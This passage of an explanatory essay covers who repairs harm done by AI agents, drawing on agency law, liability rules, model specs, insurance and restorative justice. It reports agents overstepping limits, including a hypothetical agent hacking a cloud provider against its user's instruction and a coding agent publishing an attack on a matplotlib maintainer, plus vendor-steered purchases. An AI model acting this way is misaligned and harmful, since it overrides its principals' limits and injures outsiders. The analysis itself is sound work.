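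An agreement with the affected person is much more useful. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent buys goods, an employee reviews the purchases once a week, and the company obtains a contractual right to reverse any purchase within the week. The seller has accepted this and can charge for the risk.

### A human agent's duties to both sides

Agency law offers a model for an AI agent whose user's interests conflict with an outsider's, because human agents have long faced the same conflict. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and must act for the principal's benefit throughout the relationship. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law*, a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. The agent must pass on the $1,000 saving rather than secretly keep it.

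Loyalty therefore allows a human agent who handles complaints for the firm to bargain hard, but not to break the law on its behalf. Customers who lose money because they believed the agent's lie can often sue the agent personally as well as the firm, and having followed orders is generally no defence.

Agency law also protects outsiders who deal with an agent in good faith. If the agent conceals that there is a principal, the outsider can treat the agent as the other party to the deal and sue the agent for payment. An agent who reveals the principal implicitly promises that the principal authorised the deal. This promise is called the warranty of authority, and an outsider who loses money because the principal had not authorised the deal can sue the agent.

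Under apparent authority, the principal can be liable for a deal it never authorised if its own conduct led the outsider to believe that the agent had permission. Job titles, business cards and email signatures can create that impression. The rule exists because the principal can control these signs more easily than an outsider can check them. If the agent's order for 500 units came from the account that the firm always uses for purchases, the supplier could make a good argument that the firm must honour it.

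The Davos organisers would have had a weaker argument if the agent's own messages were the only evidence that Heyneman had approved a sponsorship. If the agent had been human, they could then have sued the agent for their loss under the warranty of authority.

### Software that owns nothing

The organisers could not sue Heyneman's software, which has no money and is not a legal person. For the same reason, when an AI agent's user stays hidden, an outsider gains nothing from a right to treat the agent as the other party.

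Agency law also relies on penalties to keep agents within their instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a human agent who may spend up to $100 to send a document overnight but spends $150. If the extra spending was unauthorised, the agent must pay the $50. When software overspends, the $50 has to come from the user, one of the companies or the courier. Unlike software, a human agent also agrees to take on the role and knows that misconduct may lead to a lawsuit or even prison.

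Desai and Riedl conclude that courts should not simply apply the rules for human agents to programs. They treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look to engineering for ways to satisfy it. One tool is the application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another. For example, the supplier's API could reject an unusually large order until an employee confirms it.

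Such controls are better at stopping a bad purchase than at making sure harm is repaired well. An API that can block an order for 500 units cannot make the firm write to its customers about a leak.

Loyalty is another problem, because the company that supplies an agent can give it instructions the user never sees. *AI Agents and the Law* describes an agent that looks for an item under $500, finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the $450 one because its supplier has a deal with the seller. A supplier could steer a repair similarly. If the firm asked how to make up for the leak, the agent might recommend vouchers for the supplier's products and not mention the customers' right to complain.

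*AI Agents and the Law* therefore proposes training agents to be loyal to the user except where that would break the law, and to disclose whom they represent. Loyalty would protect the firm from a self-interested vendor. But loyalty alone would also make the agent more useful to a firm that wanted to hide the leak, so the customers need the legal limit and the disclosure at least as much.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

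OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and these partly determine what a user can get an agent to do. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. Developers direct an application within the limits OpenAI sets, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a guide for situations that instructions do not explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. The firm's customers are clearly among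 those affected, but a model can consider their circumstances without letting them choose anything.

The same revision gave users more formal control over side effects. According to the list of changes quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle". The principle was previously root-level, the highest level. Users can explicitly override user-level principles. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports that Anthropic's model Opus judged it to make no practical difference, given what users could already do.

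Some root-level rules still protect outsiders. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now puts more emphasis at that level on preventing models from exposing private personal information or breaking applicable laws. So the firm could probably tell its agent to continue an update that inconveniences contractors, but probably could not tell it to publish customers' private telephone numbers. A model must also "treat the side effects of its actions as real", even when a task looks like a test, unless somebody explicitly instructs it otherwise. This rule would be relevant to the 2026 incidents in which models entered real companies' systems during security tests.

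KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its models to make errors and risks visible and not to evade correction. Mowshowitz adds that models should flag their disagreements with decisions. Both duties belong to a section on human oversight, so they concern the people who supervise the model. An agent that sent customers the wrong date can make the error visible by reporting it to the firm, even though this leaves the customers with the wrong date.

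An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), did discuss mistakes that harm someone else, such as sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media might then amplify. The measures it listed, such as avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty, would mainly prevent such harm and would not get a false story corrected after it had spread.

### Anthropic's constitution

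Anthropic's equivalent document, published in January 2026, names the parties whose instructions its model Claude should weigh. According to The Decoder, these "principals" include Anthropic, the operators who build on its models and the end users. A customer who receives the firm's email is not a principal.

Other parts of the document give outsiders some protection. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude must first be broadly safe, so that humans can oversee it. A passage quoted in *Claude’s Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* suggests that Claude be more cautious with related tasks if an operator clearly has harmful intentions. A firm that announced a plan to deceive its customers might therefore get less help from Claude, but that does not mean anyone would warn the customers.

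Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. When a model has to repair harm, outsiders can more easily check whether it followed a rule, but a rule that users can override offers weak protection. A model with good judgment can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but customers cannot easily predict what it will do.

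Both companies also admit that their models may fall short. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* says that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and KIberblick quotes a similar warning from OpenAI.

Suppose the agent tells the firm about the leak and the firm replies, "Leave it." OpenAI's chain of command and Anthropic's list of principals help a model decide whose instructions to follow, but they do not determine who should then tell the customers, whether a customer should get money or an explanation, or how much the vendor should contribute.

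### Who has to pay when everyone was careful

The law on who must pay is also unsettled. IMDA illustrates this with an invented case that resembles the Australian gym case. Alice asks an agent sold by Company Y to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her details are in a document stored by a cloud provider, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z's servers to get her details. This prolongs the outage and makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves.

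Alice had told the agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action. In its recorded reasoning, the agent classified the hack as high-impact, but noted that Alice was asleep and the class might soon be full.

Under the law of negligence, Z and the other victims must show that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and thereby caused a loss that was not too remote. Each step causes difficulties:

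- **Duty:** Company Y could probably foresee some harm, but its relationship with strangers may be too distant to create a duty towards them.
- **Standard of care:** Alice, Y, the model's developer and Z may all have taken reasonable precautions.
- **Causation:** The recorded reasoning suggests that the agent disregarded Alice's instruction, but such records do not always reflect how a model reached its decision.
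- **Remoteness:** Hacking is an extreme step for an assistant that books classes, so a court may consider the resulting losses unforeseeable.

Remoteness may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because courts generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the type of harm, not exactly how it happened. In another of IMDA's examples, a company that runs a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other accounts, but it can foresee that people might lose money. Some members of the group also argued that agents are well known to be unpredictable, so anyone who builds or uses one accepts the risk.

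Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault. A defined group, such as the developer, Company Y and any business deploying the agent, could be liable together. Z could claim from any of them, and they would then divide the cost among themselves. To get Z paid sooner, the law could name one company to pay first.

The Singapore group was divided on this idea. Supporters wanted to spare victims a technical dispute about training data and software design. Critics worried that companies would face unlimited claims because harm from agents can spread so widely, that users might become careless, and that careful and careless companies would be treated alike. One compromise would limit liability by distance from the agent. A limit of one step would probably cover Z but not the people whose documents Z stored, even though those people may be less able to bear the loss.

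Most of the group thought existing judge-made law could handle many cases, although victims would struggle to prove theirs. Courts in the United States may take a similar approach. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo said that judges who consider AI useful to society would probably not hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Anat Lior, another law professor, pointed out that victims may not always need access to a system's inner workings. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

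Yao explains that a California law, AB 316, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. The firm could not avoid liability there merely by arguing that its agent had emailed the customers on its own initiative.

### Dividing the cost between user and developer

AB 316 doesn't determine how the user and the developer should share the cost of compensation. Yao proposes using the record of the user's interaction with the agent to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. If the user controlled each step, the agent was a tool, and the ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings apply. If the user set the goal and the agent chose the means, courts could borrow the test for independent contractors, which is based on who controlled the work. If the agent changed its own goals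 or acted without checking, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", an errand unrelated to the job.

For the delivery plan, the record would show whether the firm had asked the agent to write to customers. If an employee approved the email, the firm should probably pay most of the cost. If nobody mentioned customers, the developer is more responsible.

Employers are often not liable for an employee's frolic. The victim can still sue the employee, but if an agent's act were treated as a frolic, the victim would have nobody left to sue. Yao avoids this by combining the frolic comparison with strict liability for defective products, which would move the claim to the developer.

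According to IMDA, the EU's expanded Product Liability Directive imposes liability for damage caused by defects in AI systems that companies put on the EU market or into service after 9 December 2026. Singapore's product liability rules do not cover losses from AI. An agent the firm installed in the summer of 2026 would probably fall outside the directive. Even with a newer agent, the directive would help little if the software worked properly and the firm had given it careless instructions.

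### How paying brings influence

Whoever expects to pay for a repair will want to control it. A liability insurer, for example, can influence a repair even though it had no part in the harm.

Liability policies commonly forbid the policyholder to admit fault, promise payment or settle a claim without the insurer's consent. This is reasonable, because a firm spending the insurer's money might greatly overpay a valued customer. But the clause can also delay an apology. If the firm writes "this was entirely our fault and we will cover your losses", the insurer may refuse to pay, so the firm's lawyer may advise it to write nothing, even though the customers would benefit from a plain account of the facts.

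Some policies also press a firm to settle when it would rather fight. Suppose the customer who lost 3,000 euros offers to settle for 2,500. The insurer agrees, but the firm refuses because it thinks the customer is exaggerating. Under a hammer clause, the insurer may limit its contribution to the 2,500 euros plus the legal costs up to that point. If a court later awards 3,000 euros and the case costs another 4,000, the firm must pay 4,500 euros itself. Some versions of the clause split the extra cost between the insurer and the firm.

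An insurer's interests sometimes match those of the customers. A correction sent within the hour could prevent losses of 6,000 euros that the insurer might otherwise have to cover. The insurer may also insist on better prevention, for example by covering the agent only if an employee approves every mass email. The firm should therefore settle the terms before it uses the agent. A suitable policy would let the firm send factual warnings at any time and pay small, well-documented losses without the insurer's consent, perhaps up to 5,000 euros in total.

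Vendors also gain influence because they hold much of the evidence and can write terms that shift costs to their users. The IMDA group expected such imbalances in bargaining power to persist whether or not the law made liability depend on fault. A vendor that pays may also offer something that costs it little, such as credit for its own services.

Whoever pays for the repair should have a say in what affects its cost. The payer can ask for proof of a loss, object to an inflated claim and suggest a cheaper method that works equally well. But paying does not entitle it to decide whether customers learn about the leak, or to make the designer accept money instead when restoration is possible at a reasonable cost.

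### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund would suit Alice's case well, because the victims may have suffered losses even though everyone was careful. New Zealand has run such a scheme for accidental injuries since 1974. People it covers generally cannot sue for compensatory damages.

A fund to compensate people harmed by agents could raise its money through a levy on the companies that sell or use the agents. If 10,000 firms each paid 60 euros a year, the fund could pay 100 claims averaging 6,000 euros, before running costs.

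Standard payments would serve the designer poorly because a published scale has no entry for notes from a particular site visit. People who get money from a fund may also never hear from the firm what went wrong. A flat levy would give companies little reason to improve their agents, so the fund should charge companies more if their agents cause more claims. It could also recover money from companies that acted recklessly.

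A fund reduces the influence of the firm and its insurer, but somebody must still set its scale of payments. The companies that pay the levy will want a say in that, and the people who may need the fund should have one too.

### When the firm wants its customers told nothing

Suppose the firm's manager learns about the wrong date and the leaked contact details and tells the agent to keep quiet. The manager fears losing customers and has not yet reached the insurer. The agent's right response depends on the manager's exact instruction.

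| Instruction | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Do not offer anyone money | Comply, but do not tell customers that the firm owes them nothing |
| Do not apologise until our lawyer has read the text | Comply, and ask to send the correct date now without an apology |
| Do not name the employee who set up the agent | Comply |
| Do not tell customers about the leak | Explain the risk to them and any duty to notify, and ask the person responsible for data protection to decide |
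| Tell anyone who asks that the date was right | Refuse |
| Delete the email from the log | Refuse |

The manager may give the first three instructions because they concern the firm's money, legal position, words and staff. The last two would deceive customers or destroy evidence that the customers need. An agent that refuses them should say so openly, because the manager needs to know that the instruction was not carried out. It should not then pass the job to another agent. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's Spec now contains a similar rule against using delegation to evade prohibitions.

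The instruction to keep quiet about the leak is the hardest to judge. If the manager insists, the agent could write to the 40 customers itself. The case for this is that the customers may otherwise never find out, and one who is hiding from a stalker could be in danger.

But an agent that contacts outsiders against instructions can also cause harm. It may have misunderstood the leak, and a second mass email might expose more data. Yao describes a case from February 2026 in which a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on them after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to publish and had not reviewed the post. Letting agents go public whenever they judge that someone has behaved badly would make such cases more likely.

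It is safer to settle the matter before anything goes wrong. When the firm sets up the agent, it can authorise it to send corrections of dates and other plain facts to anyone who received the wrong ones. The firm can also name a person outside the manager's team who receives every report of a data leak and can notify customers without the manager's approval. In a business too small for that, the vendor could offer an outside contact and state in its terms when the agent will use it.

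With these arrangements, the agent sends the correct date at five past eleven, and the three customers have a chance to change their plans before they lose 6,000 euros. The agent reports the leak to the named person, who can consult the lawyer and still write to all 40 customers that day. Without these arrangements, the manager may stay silent until a customer complains. The firm would then face claims for losses it could have prevented, and the agent's log would show that it had detected the wrong date at eleven.

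## Asking harmed people what they want: meetings, apologies and money

The firm ends its notice to its 40 customers by asking what each of them needs. People who practise restorative justice begin with that question, while courts usually work out a remedy from the evidence of a loss. Restorative justice is a recent name for a family of practices, some very old, based on the idea that justice means repairing the harm from a crime instead of inflicting harm on the offender. Nearly all the evidence about these practices comes from their use in response to crime, so it applies to agents' mistakes only by analogy.

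### Whose dispute it is

In "Conflicts as Property" (1977), the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie argues that a conflict belongs to the people involved in it and is valuable to them. When lawyers and officials take it over, those people lose a chance to discuss what was right and wrong, and the victim loses a chance to understand the offender. In *Participatory justice*, a chapter of a later book, he describes the victim as losing twice, first to the offender and then to the state, which shuts the victim out of the case. He suggests that taking part may matter more than finding a solution.

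Suppose the firm's insurer and the designer's lawyer settle the loss of the drawings for 1,500 euros. Even if the sum is fair, the designer still doesn't know why the agent deleted the drawings, and nobody at the firm has heard that two clients blamed the designer for the gap in the plan.

Meetings between victims and offenders are meant to return the dispute to them, but the organisers can take it over. Wood and Suzuki (2020), in *Are conflicts property?*, argue that restorative conferences for criminal cases in most English-speaking countries raise many of the same concerns that Christie had about courts. The danger would be greater if the firm chose the facilitator, set the agenda and decided which harms were worth a meeting.

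Howard Zehr, an American criminologist, posed the restorative justice movement's best-known questions: who was harmed, what do they need, and who is obliged to meet those needs? A criminal court instead asks which law was broken, who broke it and what punishment they deserve. According to *Restorative Justice and the New Zealand Court of Appeal's Decision* (Bowen and Thompson, 1999), Zehr sees crime as harm to people and relationships, and thinks victims, offenders and the community should work out the resulting obligations together.

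Zehr's questions reveal needs that a fixed payment for each leaked phone number would not meet. One customer may need a new number, another may want only to know that the agent can no longer reach the customer list, and a third may need nothing. The obligations also fall on different people. The firm can pay for the new number, but only the other 39 recipients can delete the old one from their mailboxes.

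### How a restorative conference works

Strang, Sherman and colleagues (2013), in *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims*, describe a conference as a planned meeting at which a trained facilitator, most often a police officer, brings together offenders, victims and the people close to them. It proceeds in these steps:

1. The facilitator talks to the offender and the victim separately, explains what will happen and asks whether they agree to take part. The offender must already have accepted responsibility.
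2. If both agree, the facilitator arranges a time that suits the victim.
3. Everyone sits in a circle in a private room, and the facilitator introduces each person by their connection to the crime.
4. The offender describes what happened. The victim and the others then describe the harm.
5. Once they have described the harm fully, the facilitator invites everyone, including the offender, to suggest how to repair it. They usually reach a consensus, which the facilitator writes down and the offender signs.
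6. The facilitator files the agreement with a court, a police unit or another body that can encourage the offender to keep to it.

The meeting usually lasts one to three hours. People who would rather not meet can use shuttle mediation, in which a third person carries messages between them or they talk by telephone.

In a meeting about the deleted drawings, the manager who gave the agent access to the plan would take the offender's place. The designer might bring a colleague, and the fitter who found the drawings missing could also attend. The manager would explain that nobody had restricted the agent's permission to delete files. The designer would then describe the lost work and the two clients' complaints.

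The order of the steps matters because the manager might otherwise open with an offer of 300 euros, and the two sides would spend the afternoon haggling over it. After hearing about the clients' complaints, the manager might offer to phone both clients and explain whose mistake it was. The calls would cost almost nothing and could be worth more to the designer than another 300 euros, but the firm could not have thought of them without knowing about the complaints.

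The written agreement should include dates and amounts. The firm might promise to call the clients by Friday, pay for the five days' work within two weeks, and show the designer within a month that the agent can no longer delete other people's files. Somebody outside the firm should check that it keeps these promises.

### What the trials found

Strang and colleagues combined the results of ten randomised trials (two in Canberra, one in Indianapolis and seven in England) involving 1,879 offenders. The crimes included burglary, robbery and assault. In every trial, victims and offenders agreed to meet before a random draw determined which cases went to a conference and which got the usual treatment or another programme. This makes the comparison fairer, because people who are willing to meet probably differ from those who refuse, but it also means that the results apply only to willing people.

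Offenders in the conference groups had slightly fewer convictions or arrests over the next two years, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Nine of the ten trials found a difference in this direction. In the seven English trials, the crimes prevented would have cost society an estimated eight times as much as the conferences did. These results matter less for agents, since the firm can prevent another deletion more reliably by changing the agent's permissions than by holding a meeting.

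Evaluators also interviewed 734 victims:

| What victims said | Conference group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with how the justice system handled the case, Canberra | 60% | 46% |
| Satisfied, seven English trials | 72% | 60% |
| Satisfied, Indianapolis | 92% | 68% |
| Received an apology, Canberra | 72% | 19% |
| Received an apology, London burglaries | 96% | 7% |
| Received an apology, London robberies | 100% | 14% |
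| Expected the offender to do it to them again, Canberra | 5% | 18% |
| Would harm the offender given the chance, Canberra violence cases | 9% | 45% |

Victims in the conference groups were also far more likely to consider the apology sincere. In the London robbery trial, 79% of them did, compared with 11% of the other victims.

The differences in apologies are so large that bias is unlikely to explain them. The differences in satisfaction call for more caution, because the trials randomised offenders or cases, not individual victims, and the evaluators could not interview everyone. In London, they reached victims in 59% of the conference cases but only 42% of the others. If contented victims were more willing to give interviews, the groups may no longer have been comparable. Lawrence Sherman, one of the reviewers, had written the initial designs for all ten trials, although independent researchers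 analysed eight of them.

In Canberra, 20% of the victims in the conference group were dissatisfied, almost the same as the 21% in the court group. Some of the most dissatisfied victims had agreed to a conference that never took place. Across the trials, between 8% and 32% of planned conferences did not go ahead. An organisation should therefore offer harmed people a meeting only once it knows that the right person from its own side will attend.

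Later reviews are more cautious. Skinner, Jolliffe and colleagues' *The effect of restorative justice interventions for children and young people* (2025) examined 71 studies, 46 of which measured effects. Young people whom courts or police had referred to restorative justice were 12% less likely to offend later than similar young people in comparison groups, and those who completed it were 15% less likely. But the studies were generally weak, and every randomised trial raised some concern about bias. In most evaluations, the young people who had a conference also avoided court, while the comparison group went to court. Avoiding court reduces offending by itself, so the conferences may explain only part of the difference.

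Preparation seems worth the effort. Skinner and colleagues found larger effects among young people referred to programmes that prepared both sides or included their supporters. In the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Victims satisfied with restorative justice*, a survey of 334 participants from 2024, 82% of victims were satisfied with the conference they attended. The survey had no comparison group. According to TheLawyerMag's *Over 80 percent pleased with restorative justice conferences*, the survey report recommended in-person meetings where possible and better training for facilitators, because of rising concerns about how well they controlled the meetings.

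This evidence does not support a quick apology in a chat window. Strang and colleagues point out that their review provides no evidence for settlements that police arrange on the street just after a crime, because the trials tested only carefully prepared conferences.

A meeting about an agent's mistake could also be less effective because there is no human offender. Strang and colleagues suspect that conferences work partly because offenders feel for the person they have hurt. They left out a trial on shoplifting from companies because the shoplifters met no individual who had suffered. In a meeting about the drawings, the designer can describe the loss, but nobody in the room deleted them. The manager may feel sorry, or just unlucky. The trials are good evidence that the designer would get an explanation and an apology, but weaker evidence that the meeting would relieve the designer's anger.

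### Pressure to forgive, unequal power and refusal

A request to meet can put pressure on the harmed person. If the designer earns half of each year's income from the firm, "Can we talk this through and move on?" may sound like a condition for getting more work. The New Zealand magazine The Listener reports that even supporters of restorative justice disagree about asking victims to meet offenders before sentencing, because these meetings are often linked to sentence discounts. A victim who refuses may feel responsible for the offender's longer sentence.

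Supporters can reply that a meeting does not require forgiveness and that a good facilitator explains this beforehand. The reply is convincing only if nothing else depends on the meeting. The firm should pay for the undisputed loss whether or not the designer attends, and the invitation should come from someone who does not award the firm's contracts.

The person responsible may also feel pressure. Skinner and colleagues warn that children may agree to a conference only to avoid a worse penalty, or may not fully understand what is happening. A junior employee whose manager sends them to apologise for an agent is in a similar position. The employee may not have chosen the agent or its permissions, so the firm should send somebody who had authority over those decisions.

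Unequal power is most dangerous between people who know each other well. A violent partner can frighten a victim with a phrase that means nothing to the facilitator. Hudson and Berger (2026), in *Restorative justice processes and intimate partner violence*, a review of qualitative research, conclude that the recommendations they collected may help reduce the risks and improve results for victims. In the New Zealand survey, satisfaction was especially high among people whose cases involved family violence. This is evidence against banning such meetings altogether, but we can learn little from it about victims who were too frightened to attend.

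A firm's advantage over a freelancer is mostly money and information. The firm has the agent's log, a lawyer and plenty of time. It can reduce this advantage by giving the designer the relevant part of the log a week before the meeting, paying for an hour of independent advice, and accepting a facilitator the designer proposes.

Some people don't want a meeting. In an experiment in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, the organisers assigned cases to conferences before asking anyone to consent, and more than half of those cases did not go ahead as planned. A refusal is no evidence that the harm was small. Someone who refuses should get the same compensation, correction and explanation as someone who attends, and should be able to send a letter or a representative instead.

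### R v Clotworthy

A meeting can also produce an agreement that the authorities will not accept. Bowen and Thompson describe *R v Clotworthy*, a 1998 New Zealand case in which Clotworthy, who was drunk, stabbed a stranger six times on an Auckland street. The victim needed surgery and was left with permanent scars.

Clotworthy pleaded guilty, and the two men took part in a restorative conference before the sentencing. The victim accepted Clotworthy's apology, wanted cosmetic surgery for the scars and was adamant that Clotworthy should not go to prison. Clotworthy agreed to pay for the surgery. Two courts then changed the outcome:

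| Who decided | Payment to the victim (New Zealand dollars) | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Victim and offender, at the conference | 25,000 | The victim wanted no prison |
| District Court | 15,000 | Two years in prison, suspended, and 200 hours of community service |
| Court of Appeal | 5,000 | Three years in prison |

The District Court judge accepted that a victim cannot determine a sentence but gave the victim's wishes unusual weight. Prison would cost taxpayers at least $40,000 a year and damage Clotworthy's family, and the victim would probably never receive more than the $5,000 that Clotworthy could pay at once. The judge also saw almost no need to deter Clotworthy, whom he considered a good citizen apart from this crime.

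The Solicitor-General appealed. By law, serious violence required a prison sentence unless there were special circumstances. The Court of Appeal also gave major importance to the public interest in deterring other people. It started from five years in prison and reduced this to three because of the agreement and the other restorative elements. It said it was not expressing "any general opposition to the concept of restorative justice".

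Bowen and Thompson, who favour restorative justice, criticise the court for assuming that only prison would deter others, and suggest that a large debt to the victim might also do so. But if forgiveness and a payment could keep a violent offender out of prison, sentences would depend on how generous the victim was and how much the offender could pay. Violent people would also have a reason to press their victims for forgiveness. Van der Merwe and Skelton, who compare similar cases, conclude that courts should generally not follow victims' recommendations about the penalty, although courts in England and Wales make exceptions for certain victims who ask for leniency.

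The victim in *Clotworthy* wanted Clotworthy to pay for his surgery and to be spared prison. The court had a strong reason to override the second wish because it concerned the public, who could become victims of similar attacks. It had no such reason to deny the victim surgery, which concerned the victim himself. But the two wishes were connected, because Clotworthy could hardly pay for the surgery from prison.

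A customer of the firm may likewise forgive the leak and ask for nothing. That settles the customer's own claim, but the firm must still fix an agent that could expose other people's details. Most cases of repair after an agent's mistake involve no violence or prison sentence, so there will often be less reason than in *Clotworthy* to override what the harmed person wants.

### Apology or money

In the two Canberra trials, almost 90% of victims wanted an apology, while 38% of the conference group and 47% of the court group wanted money. Among those who wanted money, only 16% in the conference group and 12% in the court group received any. Another 11% of victims in the conference group accepted work or some other benefit instead.

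A company would be wrong to conclude from these figures that it can apologise instead of paying. The Canberra offenders were all under 30, and those in the property trial were under 18, so their victims may not have expected much money from them. A customer who has lost 3,000 euros because of a firm's email has good reason to expect payment. Many victims also wanted both an apology and money, so offering one should not rule out the other.

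Meeting face to face does not guarantee an apology. Skinner and colleagues cite British research in which only about half of the agreements from victim-offender mediation recorded a full or partial apology. Mediation often focuses on material restitution, and mediators negotiate more actively than conference facilitators do.

In the incidents of AI harm that Xiao and colleagues studied, public statements were about eight times as common as compensation. Those responsible withdrew a product or feature in 4% of cases.

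The rarer responses are harder to measure. The language model that classified the incidents agreed with human coders on 87% of judgements about which actions were taken. Errors at that rate hardly affect the conclusion that statements are common, but they could considerably change the low figure for compensation. The study also does not show what the harmed people wanted, so it cannot establish how many were content with an explanation.

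The firm can avoid guessing what customers want by keeping the apology separate from payment. It should apologise without asking for anything in return, pay the losses that customers can document, and then ask what else they want. If it sends the apology with a 50-euro voucher and a form for customers to waive further claims, they will reasonably see the apology as part of a bargain.

### Who can apologise for an agent

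*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologies by robots, chatbots and other AI systems, distinguishes three functions of an apology. An apology can comfort the recipient, show that the offender accepts the standard it broke, and tell the recipient what went wrong and what to expect in future.

The review lists 12 components of an effective apology and illustrates them with a waiter who looks at a phone and spills coffee over a customer's book. The waiter says sorry, admits carelessness, recognises the damage, explains the distraction and offers a new book. The apology also includes keeping the promise by replacing the book and putting the phone away.

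An agent cannot supply all of this. For the email with the wrong date, the 12 components might be divided as follows:

| Components | Who can supply them |
|---|---|
| Apologetic words, recognition of the damage, explanation | The agent can draft them, but a person should check them against the log |
| Taking responsibility, admitting a moral fault | The firm, which let the agent write to customers without a check |
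| Regret | A person at the firm who really feels it |
| Promising to improve, offering repair, keeping both promises | The firm, which controls the money and the agent's permissions |
| Listening, showing concern | A person at the firm |
| Asking for forgiveness | Usually nobody, because it puts pressure on the customer |

The firm can apologise sincerely even though nobody there wrote the email. It could write: "Our AI agent sent you the wrong date. We let it write to customers and didn't check its messages." The customer learns that software made the mistake and which human decision made it possible. "Our agent is very sorry" would hide that decision and suggest feelings that the agent may not have.

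Research on AI apologies mostly concerns a system and its own user, such as a robot barista and a customer. Harland and colleagues treat apology largely as a way to restore trust between the two. The results are mixed. In one early study, an apology made a robot likeable again but did less to restore people's belief in its intelligence. Harland and colleagues also warn that people can trust a system too much.

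Restoring trust is the wrong aim for many third parties. The stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list had no relationship with Andrew's agent and no reason to want one. A friendly apology from the agent would do nothing for that person unless somebody also gave the place back.

### Two apologies to Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing charts. After he closed a coding agent's request to change the software, the agent published a blog post in February 2026 accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The agent and its anonymous operator later apologized to him separately.

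The project required a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post. The technology site Ars Technica then ran an article with quotes that an AI had invented and attributed to him. He asked for a correction and an explanation, and the site admitted the fabrication in a brief statement.

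Shambaugh established from the agent's public records that it published its attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. The agent posted an apology during the same period, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept working in other projects. The apology therefore lacked the follow-through that Harland and colleagues consider part of apologizing.

The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. According to The Decoder, the operator apologised to Shambaugh and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. Shambaugh called the apology half-hearted. The operator had let the agent run for six days after the attack and did not explain why. When the agent reported the criticism, the operator had replied only, "you should act more professional".

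Shambaugh could not be sure what the operator was apologising for. He put the probability at 75% that the agent had acted without instructions, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had posed as an AI. If the operator had ordered the attack, an apology for poor supervision would have been a further deception. An outsider cannot check an anonymous apology without records, and Shambaugh had records only of the agent's public activity.

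Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. He also asked GitHub, the site where it had worked, not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would survive. The account soon became inactive. He had found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private because he did not want a witch hunt.

Shambaugh wanted to keep evidence that deleting the account would have destroyed, and he did not want anyone to pursue publishing the operator's name. An operator could have asked him in one message. One who guessed instead could easily have got this wrong, because deleting the account might have seemed the most complete repair and publishing the name the fullest form of accountability.

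### Asking without adding to the harm

Even one message can be unwelcome, especially if the original harm was an unwanted message. A customer who has had calls from strangers since the leak may dread another email from the firm. An apology the agent writes and sends on its own could be worse, because the customer would have to deal with the software that caused the trouble again, and might wonder what else it was doing with their details.

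The firm should therefore put the question in the notice it has to send anyway. A named employee should sign the notice, and the agent should not send any follow-up. The notice could ask:

- What has happened to you because of the email?
- What would help to put it right?
- Do you want to hear from us again, and if so, how?
- Would you rather deal with somebody outside the firm?

The firm should ask the open questions before listing any options, since people may otherwise choose from the list and never mention what they need most. It should still include a list, because customers may not know that the firm would pay for a new telephone number or send a written explanation. It should also make clear that nobody has to reply to get the correct date or to claim for a loss.

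The effort should match the harm. If each conference takes 12 hours of staff time to prepare and hold, 40 would take 480 hours. Most customers would probably also find the invitation absurd. The firm could instead write to all 40, telephone the three who lost money, and offer a conference to the designer, whose loss is the most personal and the hardest to price.

Suppose 26 customers reply. Three send proof of their losses, two want new telephone numbers, nine ask how the agent got their details, and 12 want no further contact. The firm can act on all of these answers without negotiating, by reimbursing the three losses, paying for the two new numbers, sending nine explanations and not contacting the other 12 again.

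The other 14 customers do not answer. Some may have nothing to ask for, while others may have missed the notice or distrust any email from the firm. The firm owes them the same correction and safer agent, but it cannot tell from their silence what else they would want.

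## Estimating the wishes of people who cannot be asked

Fourteen of the firm's 40 customers have not answered its notice, so the firm can only guess what they want beyond the correction. People also have to guess when there is no time to ask, as with some emergency steps to contain a harm, and when nobody knows who the harmed people are. For example, if an agent posts a false warning that a beach is polluted, nobody can list the families who stayed at home.

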